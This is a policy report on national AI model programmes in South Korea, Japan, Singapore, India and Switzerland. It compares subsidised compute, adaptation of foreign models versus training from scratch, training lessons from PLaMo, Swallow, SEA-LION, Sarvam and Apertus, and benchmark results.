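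The original competition continues, and the ministry expects to name its two finalists in February 2027. 이 reports that the finalists will be the first invited to join the frontier programme, although the tender is also supposed to be open to start-ups and universities. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) notes that it is uncertain how the ministry will divide work between the two programmes. Whether Motif could return as a bidder or a partner may depend on that division.

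The budget suggests that the government is betting that compute and data are the main obstacles and that Korean engineers can learn the rest. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips and the remaining 800 billion won is for training data. Any money for recruiting experienced people would have to come from the private investors who must match the state's contribution.

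The new cluster would have 13 times as many chips as Motif used, and each chip would be faster. No Korean team in the competition has yet trained on a cluster near that size, so keeping it running would test skills that Motif 3 did not require. Nam describes the goal as competing with leading Chinese open models, which is modest for a frontier programme because those models trail the best American ones.

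## Japan's GENIAC and state-provided compute

Japan has spread its support over many more developers than South Korea, which made a handful of teams compete and dropped the weakest. Japanese developers apply for help with the cost of chips for about six months at a time. The economy ministry, METI, and its research funding agency, NEDO, started the programme, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), in February 2024. According to METI's *Unleashing Japan's Generative AI Development capabilities Generative AI Accelerator Challenge*, the programme aims to raise the country's ability to develop large general-purpose models. If developers learn to train models through practice, subsidising that practice should give them the skill.

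### How the state pays for chips

METI set aside 8.4 billion yen (about $57 million) for seven recipients in the first cycle, according to Jiji Press' *国産生成AI、開発支援に84億円 企業・大学のスパコン利用補助* (2024). One of them, the University of Tokyo, built a model called Tanuki. Start-ups and other small organisations paid nothing for computing, and large companies paid half. *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (秋元, 2025), a set of ministry slides, describes the cycle's aim as building developers' basic strength.

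METI offered the chips in blocks, listed in its *計算リソースについて*. The largest was 50 machines, each with eight NVIDIA H100s, for six months. Two smaller blocks of just over 30 machines lasted two months. The planning price was 14 million yen per machine per month, or about $16 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies that Motif paid less than a third as much per chip-hour for newer chips in 2026, though METI's planning price included a 10% allowance for other costs and currency changes.

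The terms later became less generous. By the third cycle the state paid two-thirds of a small firm's costs, and applicants had to find their own commercial compute supplier. According to METI (2024), one option in the second cycle was a reserved set of chips that cost the same whether or not the team used them. This gave teams a reason not to stop a run and investigate when something looked wrong, which is when they would probably learn most.

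METI chose 20 developers for the second cycle. The first three cycles supported 53 projects, and METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) announced a fourth group that June. METI planned for the new projects to run from late July 2026 to late January 2027. The announcement gives no total cost. According to slides by the METI official 杉之尾, the supplementary budget for fiscal 2023 provided 29 billion yen for AI development, including trials of data sharing.

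METI's *「ＧＥＮＩＡＣ」の今後の公募に関する検討状況について* (2025), which sets out the planned rules for 2026, requires recipients to publish their development know-how in technical blogs, study-session talks or similar forms. They have to disclose only what they consider publishable, and need not release data, code or models. GENIAC also runs a Slack group and seminars where developers can ask each other questions. Collins's laser builders needed that kind of contact, but competing companies may still keep their most useful lessons to themselves.

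### What Preferred Networks learned from PLaMo-100B

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, had already trained a 13-billion-parameter model when it joined the first cycle. *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company used the chips to train a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch on two trillion tokens. The run took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as BLOOM and a third as many as Falcon-180B. At the reported speed, that is roughly 620,000 chip-hours. METI's largest block could have finished the run in a little over two months, but neither of the small blocks could have finished it.

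The most instructive failure involved the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. To save time, the engineers calculated this layer in an 8-bit number format. The training loss looked almost normal, yet the model did badly on benchmarks. They found the cause in smaller experiments by watching a quantity called z-loss:

L = (log Σ exp(xᵢ))²,

where xᵢ is the score for token i. The ordinary loss depends only on the differences between scores. If every score rises by 10, the model's predictions and its ordinary loss stay the same, but the logarithm inside the z-loss also rises by 10. The z-loss was much higher with the 8-bit format, so the team switched the layer to bfloat16. Abe and colleagues add that z-loss often revealed bugs more clearly than the other measures did. A newcomer watching only the ordinary loss could have missed the fault until the run was over.

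The engineers also dropped parallel layers, a shortcut from their earlier model that performs two of the main calculations in each layer at the same time instead of one after the other. The shortcut had seemed harmless at first, but the damage became clearer as development went on. They tested embedding normalisation, a step BigScience had kept in BLOOM as a precaution, but rejected it because it made the model worse at writing text.

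The team did some of its learning during the run. For the first 1.5 trillion tokens, it prepared its Japanese web text with an existing tool. It then built its own process for the remaining half-trillion, partly because it had gained the confidence to do so through the project. Training was stable throughout, but Abe and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their two precautions against instability were responsible, because a second full run would have cost too much.

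In its best-known result, PLaMo-100B beat GPT-4 by 73.8 to 72.2 on Jaster, a collection of Japanese tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. The lead came from one of the six categories, basic linguistic analysis, in which PLaMo scored 57.9 and GPT-4 scored 25.5. On the other five, GPT-4 averaged 81.6 and PLaMo 77.0. On a test of Japanese conversation, PLaMo scored 7.78 out of 10, well below GPT-4's 8.93 and slightly below the 8.00 of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is probably the fairer comparison.

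### PLaMo 2 and the case for learning

The company's next series used far less compute and did better. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the untuned models with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen that the Tokyo company ABEJA adapted for Japanese. JMMLU is a Japanese counterpart of MMLU, and the next column covers only its questions on Japanese idioms, civics, geography and history. Japanese writing is scored out of 100, and all other scores are percentages.

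| Model | MMLU | JMMLU | Japan-specific questions | Japanese writing | Coding (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B | 60.3 | 57.5 | 85 | 74.7 | 22.0 |
| PLaMo 2 31B | 68.1 | 67.2 | 90 | 81.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 78.6 | 84 | 58.7 | 46.3 |
| ABEJA's adapted Qwen | 82.6 | 80.2 | 91 | 77.4 | 21.3 |

(A second table in the report gives PLaMo 2 31B's JMMLU score to a smaller model and the smaller model's to it, which looks like a slip.)

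PLaMo 2 31B took about 3.7 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a third as many as PLaMo-100B, yet it scored higher than PLaMo-100B on every test here. This fits the idea that developers get better at training models with practice.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from practice. The new model started from the weights of a smaller one, and the figure excludes that smaller model's training. If that was the 8-billion-parameter PLaMo 2, the combined total would still be only 55% of PLaMo-100B's. The old model also translated and paraphrased text for the new one, and Microsoft's open Phi-3.5 wrote many of the mathematics problems. A team that only kept up with published methods would also have made large gains, given the field-wide progress that Mertens and colleagues measured.

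To save memory on long texts, PLaMo 2 combined a state-space component with attention limited to the most recent 2,048 tokens. The finished model could not retrieve a phone number, or even a passkey, from before that window. To find out whether poor training was to blame, the engineers tested a state-space model from TII in Abu Dhabi. It found the passkeys but had trouble with phone numbers even in short texts, which suggested that the design was at fault. The engineers then widened PLaMo 2's attention window to 32,000 tokens and trained it further. Retrieval began to improve after about a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the original training, but the wider window lost the memory savings that the design was meant to provide.

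METI also selected Preferred Networks for the second cycle, but it is unclear whether those chips went into PLaMo 2.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

The table also shows why a company might adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch. ABEJA's adaptation of Qwen beat PLaMo 2 31B by 13 points on JMMLU and matched it on questions about Japan, although it scored less than half as high as the original Qwen on coding. GENIAC allows this approach. Under the third cycle's version of METI's *計算リソースについて*, a team could use subsidised chips to continue pretraining a foreign model, but could use them for fine-tuning only if the model was developed in Japan.

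Rakuten, an online retailer, joined that cycle with a plan for a "lightweight" Japanese model with better memory, according to RCR Wireless's *Rakuten gets involved in Japanese gen AI initiative*. In March 2026 the company released Rakuten AI 3.0, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model.

Users soon noticed that its configuration file listed DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, as the model type. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that the number of layers and their width also matched DeepSeek's, and that a dispute followed over Rakuten's handling of the original licence. Coinlive reports that Rakuten had not named its starting model. Rakuten's model card credits only "the best from the open-source community" and the company's own data and engineering.

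Neither outlet is a strong source, and a matching configuration proves only that the models share a design. A team could copy the design and train new weights, as South Korea's rules allowed. But a company that had pretrained a 671-billion-parameter model from scratch would surely have said so, which makes adaptation much more likely. It is less clear whether Rakuten did continued pretraining, which GENIAC's rules covered, or only fine-tuning, which they did not cover for a foreign model.

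*RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, posted by rakuten-junliu, an account that appears to belong to a Rakuten employee, lists the model's MMLU score as 85.3%, far above PLaMo 2 31B's. If most of that performance came from DeepSeek, the score is weak evidence of Rakuten's ability to train models. The project may still have been a commercial success, since Rakuten (2025) claimed that the model could cut the cost of running its own services by up to 90%. The subsidy would then have bought a useful product and some experience of handling a very large model, but not experience of pretraining one.

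### The move to specialised models

The fourth cycle continues in this direction. METI's *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026) describes all 16 projects, and none is a general-purpose language model trained from scratch. They include models for surgery, car repair, taxis and second-hand shopping. METI classes only one as a language project, Sakana AI's, which builds on an open model to keep costs low. Preferred Networks is using its grant to improve a model that searches for new materials.

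Stockmark, another Japanese language-model developer, has a grant to prepare industrial data under a separate part of GENIAC. Its project includes software that interviews experienced workers and writes down their tacit knowledge.

These choices suit a ministry that wants companies to use AI. The planned rules for 2026 gave applicants extra points for trials with customers, and allowed a full year only for projects that built a model from scratch and included such trials. But fewer teams will practise large-scale pretraining as a result. METI has planned a separate project to build a domestic multimodal model for robots, and pretraining skill may develop there instead.

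### Whether subsidised compute builds skill

Besides better models for the same compute, we would want to see the engineers stay and other teams adopt their methods. There is little public evidence on whether the engineers have stayed. Daisuke Okanohara helped manage PLaMo-100B and also represented Preferred Networks in the second cycle, but a senior manager's staying doesn't show that the engineers who learned from the failed experiments did too.

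Shared methods are easier to trace. Preferred Networks cleaned its Japanese text with a filter from LLM-jp, a publicly funded research group, and followed steps similar to those used to build the Swallow models, which other researchers had adapted from foreign models. LLM-jp's software also ran the Jaster tests. For PLaMo 2, the company reused questions that native speakers had written for an LLM-jp dataset, but replaced many of the answers because of formatting mistakes. Japanese teams clearly build on each other's work, but this does not show that METI's sharing rule made a difference, because the tools were public and any company could have used them without joining GENIAC.

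There also appears to be no comparison between supported firms and similar firms without support. This matters because METI picks promising applicants. Preferred Networks had already trained a model, and Abe and colleagues thank 18 people on its computing-cluster team. The firm might have improved nearly as quickly by renting its own chips. Firms outside GENIAC may also benefit from public money, since METI subsidises domestic data centres that AI developers can use. The ministry could better estimate GENIAC's effect by tracking both the applicants that narrowly won selection and those that narrowly missed it.

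A smaller scheme may give clearer evidence about beginners. GENIAC's 2026 prize contest includes a section in which students who can't normally get enough computing power will develop an open model for robots. The prizes total about 30 million yen, and METI is adding computing and other support worth around 400 million yen. METI's stated reason is that the experience of building a model will raise Japan's technical level.

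## Adapting foreign models in Singapore and India

Rakuten probably adapted a Chinese model, and most national projects that disclose a starting point have also built on a foreign one. Singapore's SEA-LION project has used foreign models for several generations. Sarvam, an Indian start-up, adapted a French model in 2025 and less than a year later released two larger models trained from scratch. Sarvam is therefore a useful test of whether adapting a model prepares a team to build one.

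### The steps of continued pretraining

*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) describes each step of continued pretraining in detail. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues at the Tokyo Institute of Technology adapted three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 to Japanese and called the resulting models Swallow.

A team begins by choosing the base model, which fixes the network's design and size. It may then extend the vocabulary, the list of tokens the model can read and write. Llama 2, which Meta had trained mostly on English, split the Japanese character for "cat" into three tokens that meant nothing on their own. Fujii and colleagues added 11,176 Japanese tokens to its 32,000. Each new token needs a vector, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The researchers initially set each new token's vector to the average of the vectors for the pieces it replaced. The new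 vocabulary cut the number of tokens in their Japanese corpus by 56%, so the same amount of computing covered about 2.3 times as much text.

The next step is to mix the training text. A model trained further only on Japanese tends to lose some of its English, because the new training changes parameters that held its old skills. The usual remedy, called replay, is to mix in some of the model's original training text. Fujii and colleagues trained on about 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese and 10% English. Meta had not released Llama 2's training text, so the researchers substituted scientific papers and web pages from the Falcon team's RefinedWeb corpus.

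The team also has to raise the learning rate, which developers usually reduce to a very low value by the end of pretraining. If the new rate is too high, the model forgets more than it should, and if it is too low, the model learns little. Swallow's largest version used half the peak rate of the two smaller ones.

Finally, the team has to repeat post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. Further pretraining can undo the original developer's post-training, so teams often start from a version of the model without it.

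### What Swallow gained and lost

Fujii and colleagues compared Swallow with Llama 2 on eight Japanese tests and six English ones. The table shows the averages.

| Size | Japanese, Llama 2 | Japanese, Swallow | English, Llama 2 | English, Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32.0 | 39.4 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| 13 billion | 39.6 | 46.3 | 54.0 | 49.2 |
| 70 billion | 48.3 | 55.3 | 62.7 | 60.4 |

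Every model gained about seven points in Japanese, and the largest lost the least in English. Most of the change was in factual knowledge. The smallest model's score rose from 34.1 to 59.7 on one set of Japanese questions but fell from 62.7 to 48.4 on English trivia. The largest gain came in the first 20 billion tokens of training, although scores were still rising at 100 billion.

The vocabulary extension made training more efficient but did not consistently raise scores, and it made summaries 5–15% worse. Adding pairs of translated sentences improved translation and had no clear effect on anything else.

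The choice of base model mattered about as much as the adaptation. The unadapted 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was slightly better at Japanese than the adapted 7-billion-parameter model. It was also far better than PLaMo-13B, which Preferred Networks had trained from scratch before PLaMo-100B and which averaged 29.2. Swallow scored 17 points higher than PLaMo-13B, and ten of those points were already present in Llama 2 before Fujii and colleagues adapted it. We can therefore learn little about a team from the score of the model it adapted, though the comparison does not show that Meta was more skilled, because the models did not have equal training compute.

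### What adapters do not practise

A team adapting a foreign model still has to collect and clean text in the new language, split the model across many chips, run small trials and build tests. Fujii and colleagues chose their mix of Japanese and English text through preliminary experiments. They also thank an engineer at Sakana AI for advice on training and one at Fujitsu for advice on vocabulary.

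Meta had already chosen Llama 2's design, size, starting values and mixture of two trillion tokens of text, and had kept the original run stable. Swallow trained on a twentieth as many tokens as Llama 2, and so used about a twentieth of the compute. At that scale, a team can notice a mistake and start again, and it never has to decide how to spend a budget that covers only one full run. The skills adapters miss are mostly the ones people mean when they describe frontier training as tacit.

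### Singapore's changing bases

AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore, builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival model for the region, SEA-LION 3.5 came in two versions, one adapted from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. The two main versions of SEA-LION 4 were Gemma, trained further on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, and Alibaba's Qwen, trained further on about 100 billion tokens in seven.

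*SEA-LION-v4.8* (September 2026) describes another change of base model, this time to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. SEA-HELM is the project's own set of tests in seven Southeast Asian languages.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 30 billion | 120 billion |
| Active parameters | 3 billion | 12 billion |
| Further pretraining | 150 billion tokens | 33.5 billion tokens |
| Time on 32 NVIDIA H200 chips | 114 hours | 187 hours |
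| SEA-HELM, Nemotron 3 | 46.06 | 49.30 |
| SEA-HELM, SEA-LION | 51.57 | 63.44 |

The two pretraining runs took about 9,600 chip-hours in total. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, they would have cost less than $40,000, excluding post-training, data and salaries. The smaller run used less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Falcon-180B.

The larger model improved by 14 points and the smaller one by under six, even though the larger model was trained on less than a quarter as much new text. Something other than the quantity of text must explain the difference. The larger network may have learned more from each token, or post-training may have accounted for more of the improvement. SEA-LION's post-training used the same kind of distillation as Motif 3, but Motif distilled from copies of its own model, whereas the SEA-LION team describes its teacher only as a stronger model. Some of the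 gain therefore may have come from a second outside developer.

This time the team kept NVIDIA's vocabulary, because changing it would have meant altering the trained parameters that handle each token. As a result, Khmer, Lao and Tamil text took about five times as many tokens as in the previous SEA-LION, so each training example holds less text in these languages and the model costs more to run. *SEA-LION-v4.8* concludes that more training data cannot fully make up for this. The new pretraining text also had no dedicated Filipino component, although Filipino matters to the project.

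The project argues that adapting an existing model produces large regional gains without the expense of a new foundation model. A lack of people is probably not the main reason for adapting. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 authors, nearly all at AI Singapore, while Motif credited 27 contributors for a model it trained from scratch, though authors may do very different amounts of work.

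When a team switches to a new base model, it also discards the parameters from its previous adaptation. It keeps its datasets, tests and experience of adapting, and starts from a better model that someone else built. This is an inexpensive way to follow the frontier, but a team may do it several times without getting any closer to pretraining its own model.

### Sarvam-M

Sarvam had pretrained a model before it adapted one. Its first model, Sarvam 1, had two billion parameters and came out in October 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Indian AI lab Sarvam's new models are a major bet*. NVIDIA's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* reports that Sarvam trained it from scratch on H100 chips in India. Pratyush Kumar, one of Sarvam's two founders, had done AI research at IBM and Microsoft and worked with AI4Bharat, an Indian-language research group, according to Financial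 Express' *Emerging Entrepreneurs*.

In May 2025 Sarvam released Sarvam-M, which it built on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The Indian government had already chosen Sarvam to build a sovereign model, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI Launches 24B Parameter Open-Source LLM for Indian Languages* (2025).

Sarvam AI trained Sarvam-M without continued pretraining. The company's paper, *Sarvam-M*, describes two stages of post-training. The engineers first reduced 11.5 million public prompts to 3.7 million and translated about a third of them into ten Indian languages. They had other developers' models write the answers, and judged DeepSeek-R1's the best in formal Indian-language text. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, instruction following, code and translation, in that order. They found this worked best on problems the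 model already solved about a fifth of the time. Easier problems reduced the gains in accuracy by up to 6%, and harder ones slowed training.

Sarvam-M scored 79% on a version of MMLU in Indian languages, compared with 64% for Mistral Small. On the English original, it scored 87%, one point below Mistral Small. On school mathematics in Indian languages written in Roman letters, Sarvam-M scored 82% and Mistral Small 44%. Sarvam-M worked through each problem at length before answering, which Mistral Small was not built to do, so part of the improvement came from longer reasoning rather than better Indian-language skills.

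Sarvam also tried to extend Mistral's vocabulary with tokens for Indian languages. The model lost a significant amount of knowledge, and extensive fine-tuning did not restore it. Swallow's engineers had extended a model's vocabulary in much the same way without general damage, but they then continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens so the model could learn what the new tokens meant. Sarvam skipped that step and concluded that it needed to pretrain its own models with an efficient vocabulary. Swallow's results suggest that continued pretraining might have been enough, although Swallow had to add only one language.

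### Subsidised chips and NVIDIA's engineers

The IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that supported Sarvam, has a budget of 10,372 crore (103.72 billion) rupees, or a little over $1 billion. According to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, about 44% goes to computing and 19% to foundation models. By June 2026 the mission had more than 45,000 chips available for shared use, not counting the planned Cerebras machine. By August, 237 projects had used the subsidised computing.

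According to Free Press Journal's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, Kumar said that about 20 start-ups got a 40% discount on chips. He said the government paid the subsidy to cloud companies and gave Sarvam no money directly. PIB, the government's press office, puts the financial and computing support for Sarvam at 246.72 crore rupees, somewhat under $30 million.

Sarvam announced its two new models, both mixture-of-experts models, at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 18 February 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* states that the company trained them from scratch in India, the smaller on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion. Sarvam 105B uses about 10.3 billion parameters for each token, so training it took roughly 7.4 × 10²³ operations, a fifth as many as Falcon-180B and about three-quarters as many as Motif 3.

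On 4,096 H100 chips running at 30% of their theoretical speed, such a run would take about a week. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, it would cost no more than $3 million. If these assumptions are roughly right, the state's support was worth several times the cost of the final pretraining run. The rest could have covered the smaller model, reinforcement learning and many failed trials.

NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* reports that Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long pretraining runs, and that it was hard to keep thousands of chips synchronized with general-purpose training software. Sarvam reached 4,096 chips with little loss of efficiency using NVIDIA's networking equipment and Megatron-LM, the public software that BigScience had also used. This is a vendor's advertisement, so it may make the solution sound neater than it was, but newcomers to large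 clusters would be expected to have these difficulties.

Sarvam AI and NVIDIA describe NVIDIA's role differently. Sarvam wrote that it developed and carried out every stage of training in-house, and thanked NVIDIA for close collaboration and for software libraries. NVIDIA wrote that its engineers helped build the models, including a smaller one with three billion parameters. Both accounts could be accurate if Sarvam ran the training and NVIDIA's engineers helped with problems Sarvam couldn't solve alone. Either way, Sarvam, like BigScience, had access to experienced people as well as public software.

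NVIDIA also worked with BharatGen, another government-backed Indian project, which ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* calls India's flagship sovereign AI initiative. At the same summit, BharatGen unveiled Param2, a 17-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for Indian languages. NVIDIA therefore contributed to both of the main Indian models launched there.

### How good Sarvam's models were

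Sarvam AI compared Sarvam 105B with open models of similar size and found it competitive. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, it scored 81.7, while Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air scored 81.4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 80.8. Sarvam also reports that its model won about 90% of Indian-language comparisons with rivals. Sarvam designed that test itself, using 110 prompts translated into 22 languages and Google's Gemini 3 as the judge.

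Independent scores were lower. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives these results from April 2026 on its Intelligence Index.

| About 100 billion parameters | Score | About 30 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 | 28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Qwen3 30B | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Qwen3 32B | 17 |
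| Sarvam 105B | 18 | Sarvam 30B | 12 |

Sarvam-M had scored 8, so the new models were a clear advance for Sarvam, but each came last in its group. A team that had adapted Nemotron Cascade 2 would have started with a score of 28, far above either new model's score.

Much of the gap seems to come from post-training. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of the tasks in a hard test of command-line work, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. It also did badly on a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, because it guessed when other models declined to answer. Neither result suggests that pretraining failed. On Artificial Analysis's combined measure of tool use, Sarvam 105B was slightly ahead of GLM-4.5-Air, and LG's later improvement in South Korea shows that a developer can quickly correct weaknesses in tool use. However, Sarvam's evidence that its model has as much knowledge as its rivals comes mostly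 from its own tests.

### Whether adaptation was a stepping stone

Some of the work on Sarvam-M reappears in the later models. Sarvam again used a form of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Motif also used. It again removed problems that were too easy, and it extended the idea by giving the model more attempts at problems near the limit of its ability. The failed vocabulary extension gave Sarvam a practical reason to design a new vocabulary, which covers 22 Indian languages. The later models were also strongest in mathematics and short programming problems, which Sarvam-M had been trained on, and weak in command-line work, which it had not. But almost every developer trains its models on mathematics, so the match may be a coincidence.

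There is much less evidence that Sarvam-M helped with pretraining, since it involved none. The company more likely gained that experience from Sarvam 1. It went from two billion parameters to a three-billion-parameter model and then to the two large ones, a sequence much like Motif's. It also benefited from published methods, using DeepSeek's compressed attention in Sarvam 105B and drawing on CISPO for that model's reinforcement learning. Between Sarvam 1 and the 2026 models, the company also gained subsidised chips and help from NVIDIA's engineers.

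The order of events further weakens the stepping-stone claim. The government chose Sarvam AI to build a sovereign model before Sarvam-M came out, so the decision did not depend on how well the adaptation went. Sarvam wrote that it learned to build datasets and train large models through the 2026 effort itself, and did not mention Sarvam-M as preparation. The company has an obvious reason to credit its latest project, but its account fits the other evidence.

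Adaptation probably gave Sarvam a head start in post-training, while compute, public recipes, NVIDIA's help and a small earlier model account for most of its progress in pretraining. Sarvam's case can't show how much each of these factors mattered, because they all arrived within about 16 months. It also can't show what would have happened without Sarvam-M.

Sarvam has continued to do both kinds of work. It adapted a small Gemma model for translation, partly because Gemma splits Indian text into fewer tokens than the alternatives, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*. In November 2026 it also released an improved Sarvam 105B, trained on newer NVIDIA chips. Sarvam compares this version with cheap, lightweight models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, using scores from its own tests. Its choice of rivals indicates that it is no longer aiming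 at the frontier with this model, regardless of what its engineers could achieve.

That month the mission also presented EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, and two small models that the start-up ZenteiQ trained from scratch on Google's chips. *India's AI Push* (Gupta, 2026) reports the launch of another model, Chariot-1, whose developer claims it represents Indian-language text with up to 2.5 times fewer tokens. If some of the teams behind these models had adapted models before and others had not, independent scores for their models could show whether the experience helped.

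### Whose models governments adapt

Three-fifths of the foreign models that national projects build on are American, according to CNAS. As of mid-2026, Meta's Llama was the most common base model, with Gemma and Mistral tied for second. Chinese base models were rare before 2025, but projects in six countries have since used them. Projects in five of those countries use Qwen: Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

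The open-model market as a whole has moved further towards Chinese models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) estimates that Chinese models made up 50–60% of recent adoption of new open models, and American ones 25–30%. Government projects may lag because they take longer to plan, or because officials are wary of Chinese suppliers.

The institute argues that middle powers should adapt open models and invest in data, tools and skilled people. It believes that national models trained from scratch quickly become obsolete and that most of the economic value lies in using AI. In a foreword to the report, Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, says his country chose Gemma because sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer".

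The low scores of Sarvam's models support the argument about obsolescence. According to CNAS, governments that train from scratch anyway often do so because they fear losing access to foreign models. A developer cannot take back parameters a country has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones. A country that had only adapted models would then have an ageing model and a team that had never pretrained one. Singapore's switch from Qwen to Nemotron shows that a country can change suppliers within a single release, as long as someone still publishes good open models.

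## Switzerland's Apertus and France's Mistral

Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. The larger version, released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, one of the Llama models that other governments adapt. Few national projects have come this close to a comparison at equal compute. France's best-known developer, Mistral, is a private company with experienced founders and much more money than the Apertus project.

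### A university team on a public supercomputer

Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The Swiss Confederation funded the work, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025). The team trained on the Alps supercomputer for several months, using between 2,048 and 4,096 of its 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 chips. The smaller of the two models has 8 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) estimates that training the larger one took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1.8 times as many as Falcon-180B.

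Each of the 17 core team members worked at one of the two universities. Alps had never run a job this large, whereas Meta had already trained OPT-175B and two earlier generations of Llama. The Swiss team had experienced help with data. Much of its text came from Hugging Face's public FineWeb collections, and the team thanks Guilherme Penedo, first author of the RefinedWeb paper for Falcon.

### The cost of the data rules

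Website owners can tell AI companies not to collect their pages by listing the companies' crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Most developers who respect these files check them only when they collect a page. The Apertus team checked the files of up to two million large sites in January 2025, then deleted all pages from sites that had opted out, including copies collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The team also masked email addresses and bank account numbers, dropped the most toxic 5% of web pages in nine languages, and used only code with a permissive licence.

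To stop the model from reciting its training text, the team used a method called Goldfish loss. The model skips about 2% of the tokens in each passage during training, so it never learns the complete sequence. The 50 preceding tokens determine whether the model skips a token, so it skips the same ones in every identical copy of a passage.

The team tested this by inserting passages from old books into the training text up to 128 times. The finished models generally reproduced them no better than books they had never seen. The method failed on 22 of 10,672 passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. Copies elsewhere on the web had different line breaks, so the method hid different tokens in them, and the model could learn from one copy the tokens hidden in another.

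For post-training, the team applied a stricter rule and rejected any dataset whose licence restricted commercial use or redistribution. To measure how this filter affected performance, they fine-tuned an unfinished 8-billion-parameter model on a public instruction dataset with and without it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report an average drop of 5.8%, but the figures they cite match their results for a single test of social bias. The average of all 13 scores fell from 46.6 to 43.5, or 6.6%.

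The whole drop comes from two versions of MMLU, and the other 11 scores average the same with and without the filter. The score fell from 51.3% to 25.3% on the stricter version, about the level of random guessing, and from 53.8% to 39.1% on the more lenient one. Part of the drop probably occurred because the model failed to give answers in the required form. The finished 8-billion-parameter model, tuned on a different filtered mixture, scored 60.9% on MMLU, so the rule may have done little lasting harm to performance.

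These measurements leave out sources the team never considered using. Meta has not released Llama's training text, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues repeat allegations that many such models were trained on large amounts of illegally used material. If that material includes high-quality books, Llama had an advantage that the 8% figure does not reflect.

### A stable run on an unreliable machine

Training went more smoothly than the team expected, with no major loss spikes. The 70-billion-parameter model produced an invalid number once, probably because of a hardware fault. The engineers returned to a saved copy of the model and trained it on the same text again without trouble.

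The Apertus team made one risky change late in the run, switching to an 8-bit number format to save time. Training became about 26% faster, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply. The team went back to an earlier copy of the model and finished in bfloat16. Other developers have had mixed results with 8-bit numbers. Motif later used them successfully in part of its model, while Preferred Networks had found that they damaged the last layer of PLaMo-100B.

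The supercomputer caused more trouble than the model. Early runs on 2,048 chips varied unpredictably in speed, mainly because of slow file storage and a fault in NVIDIA's driver. A separate fault in the Linux kernel crashed whole machines. Linux also sometimes filled the AI chip's memory with other data, leaving too little for training, because the GH200 lets its processor and AI chip share memory.

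CSCS engineers worked through these problems with their suppliers. They moved the data to faster storage, turned off the faulty driver feature, patched the kernel and checked each machine's free memory before adding it to a job. By the end, each of the 4,096 chips ran about 80% as fast as a chip in a 32-chip test. Little of what the engineers needed to know was specific to language models. A good supercomputing centre like CSCS already has such knowledge or can get it from its suppliers.

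### The small model matched Llama and the large one did not

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the models before post-training, using the same public test software. MMLU is in English, Global-MMLU covers 15 languages, and INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages. SwitzerlandQA is the team's own test about Switzerland. Scores are percentages.

| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
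|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (average of six tests) | 65.8 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| MMLU | 61.6 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 75.9 |
| Global-MMLU | 55.3 | 52.1 | 58.2 | 69.8 |
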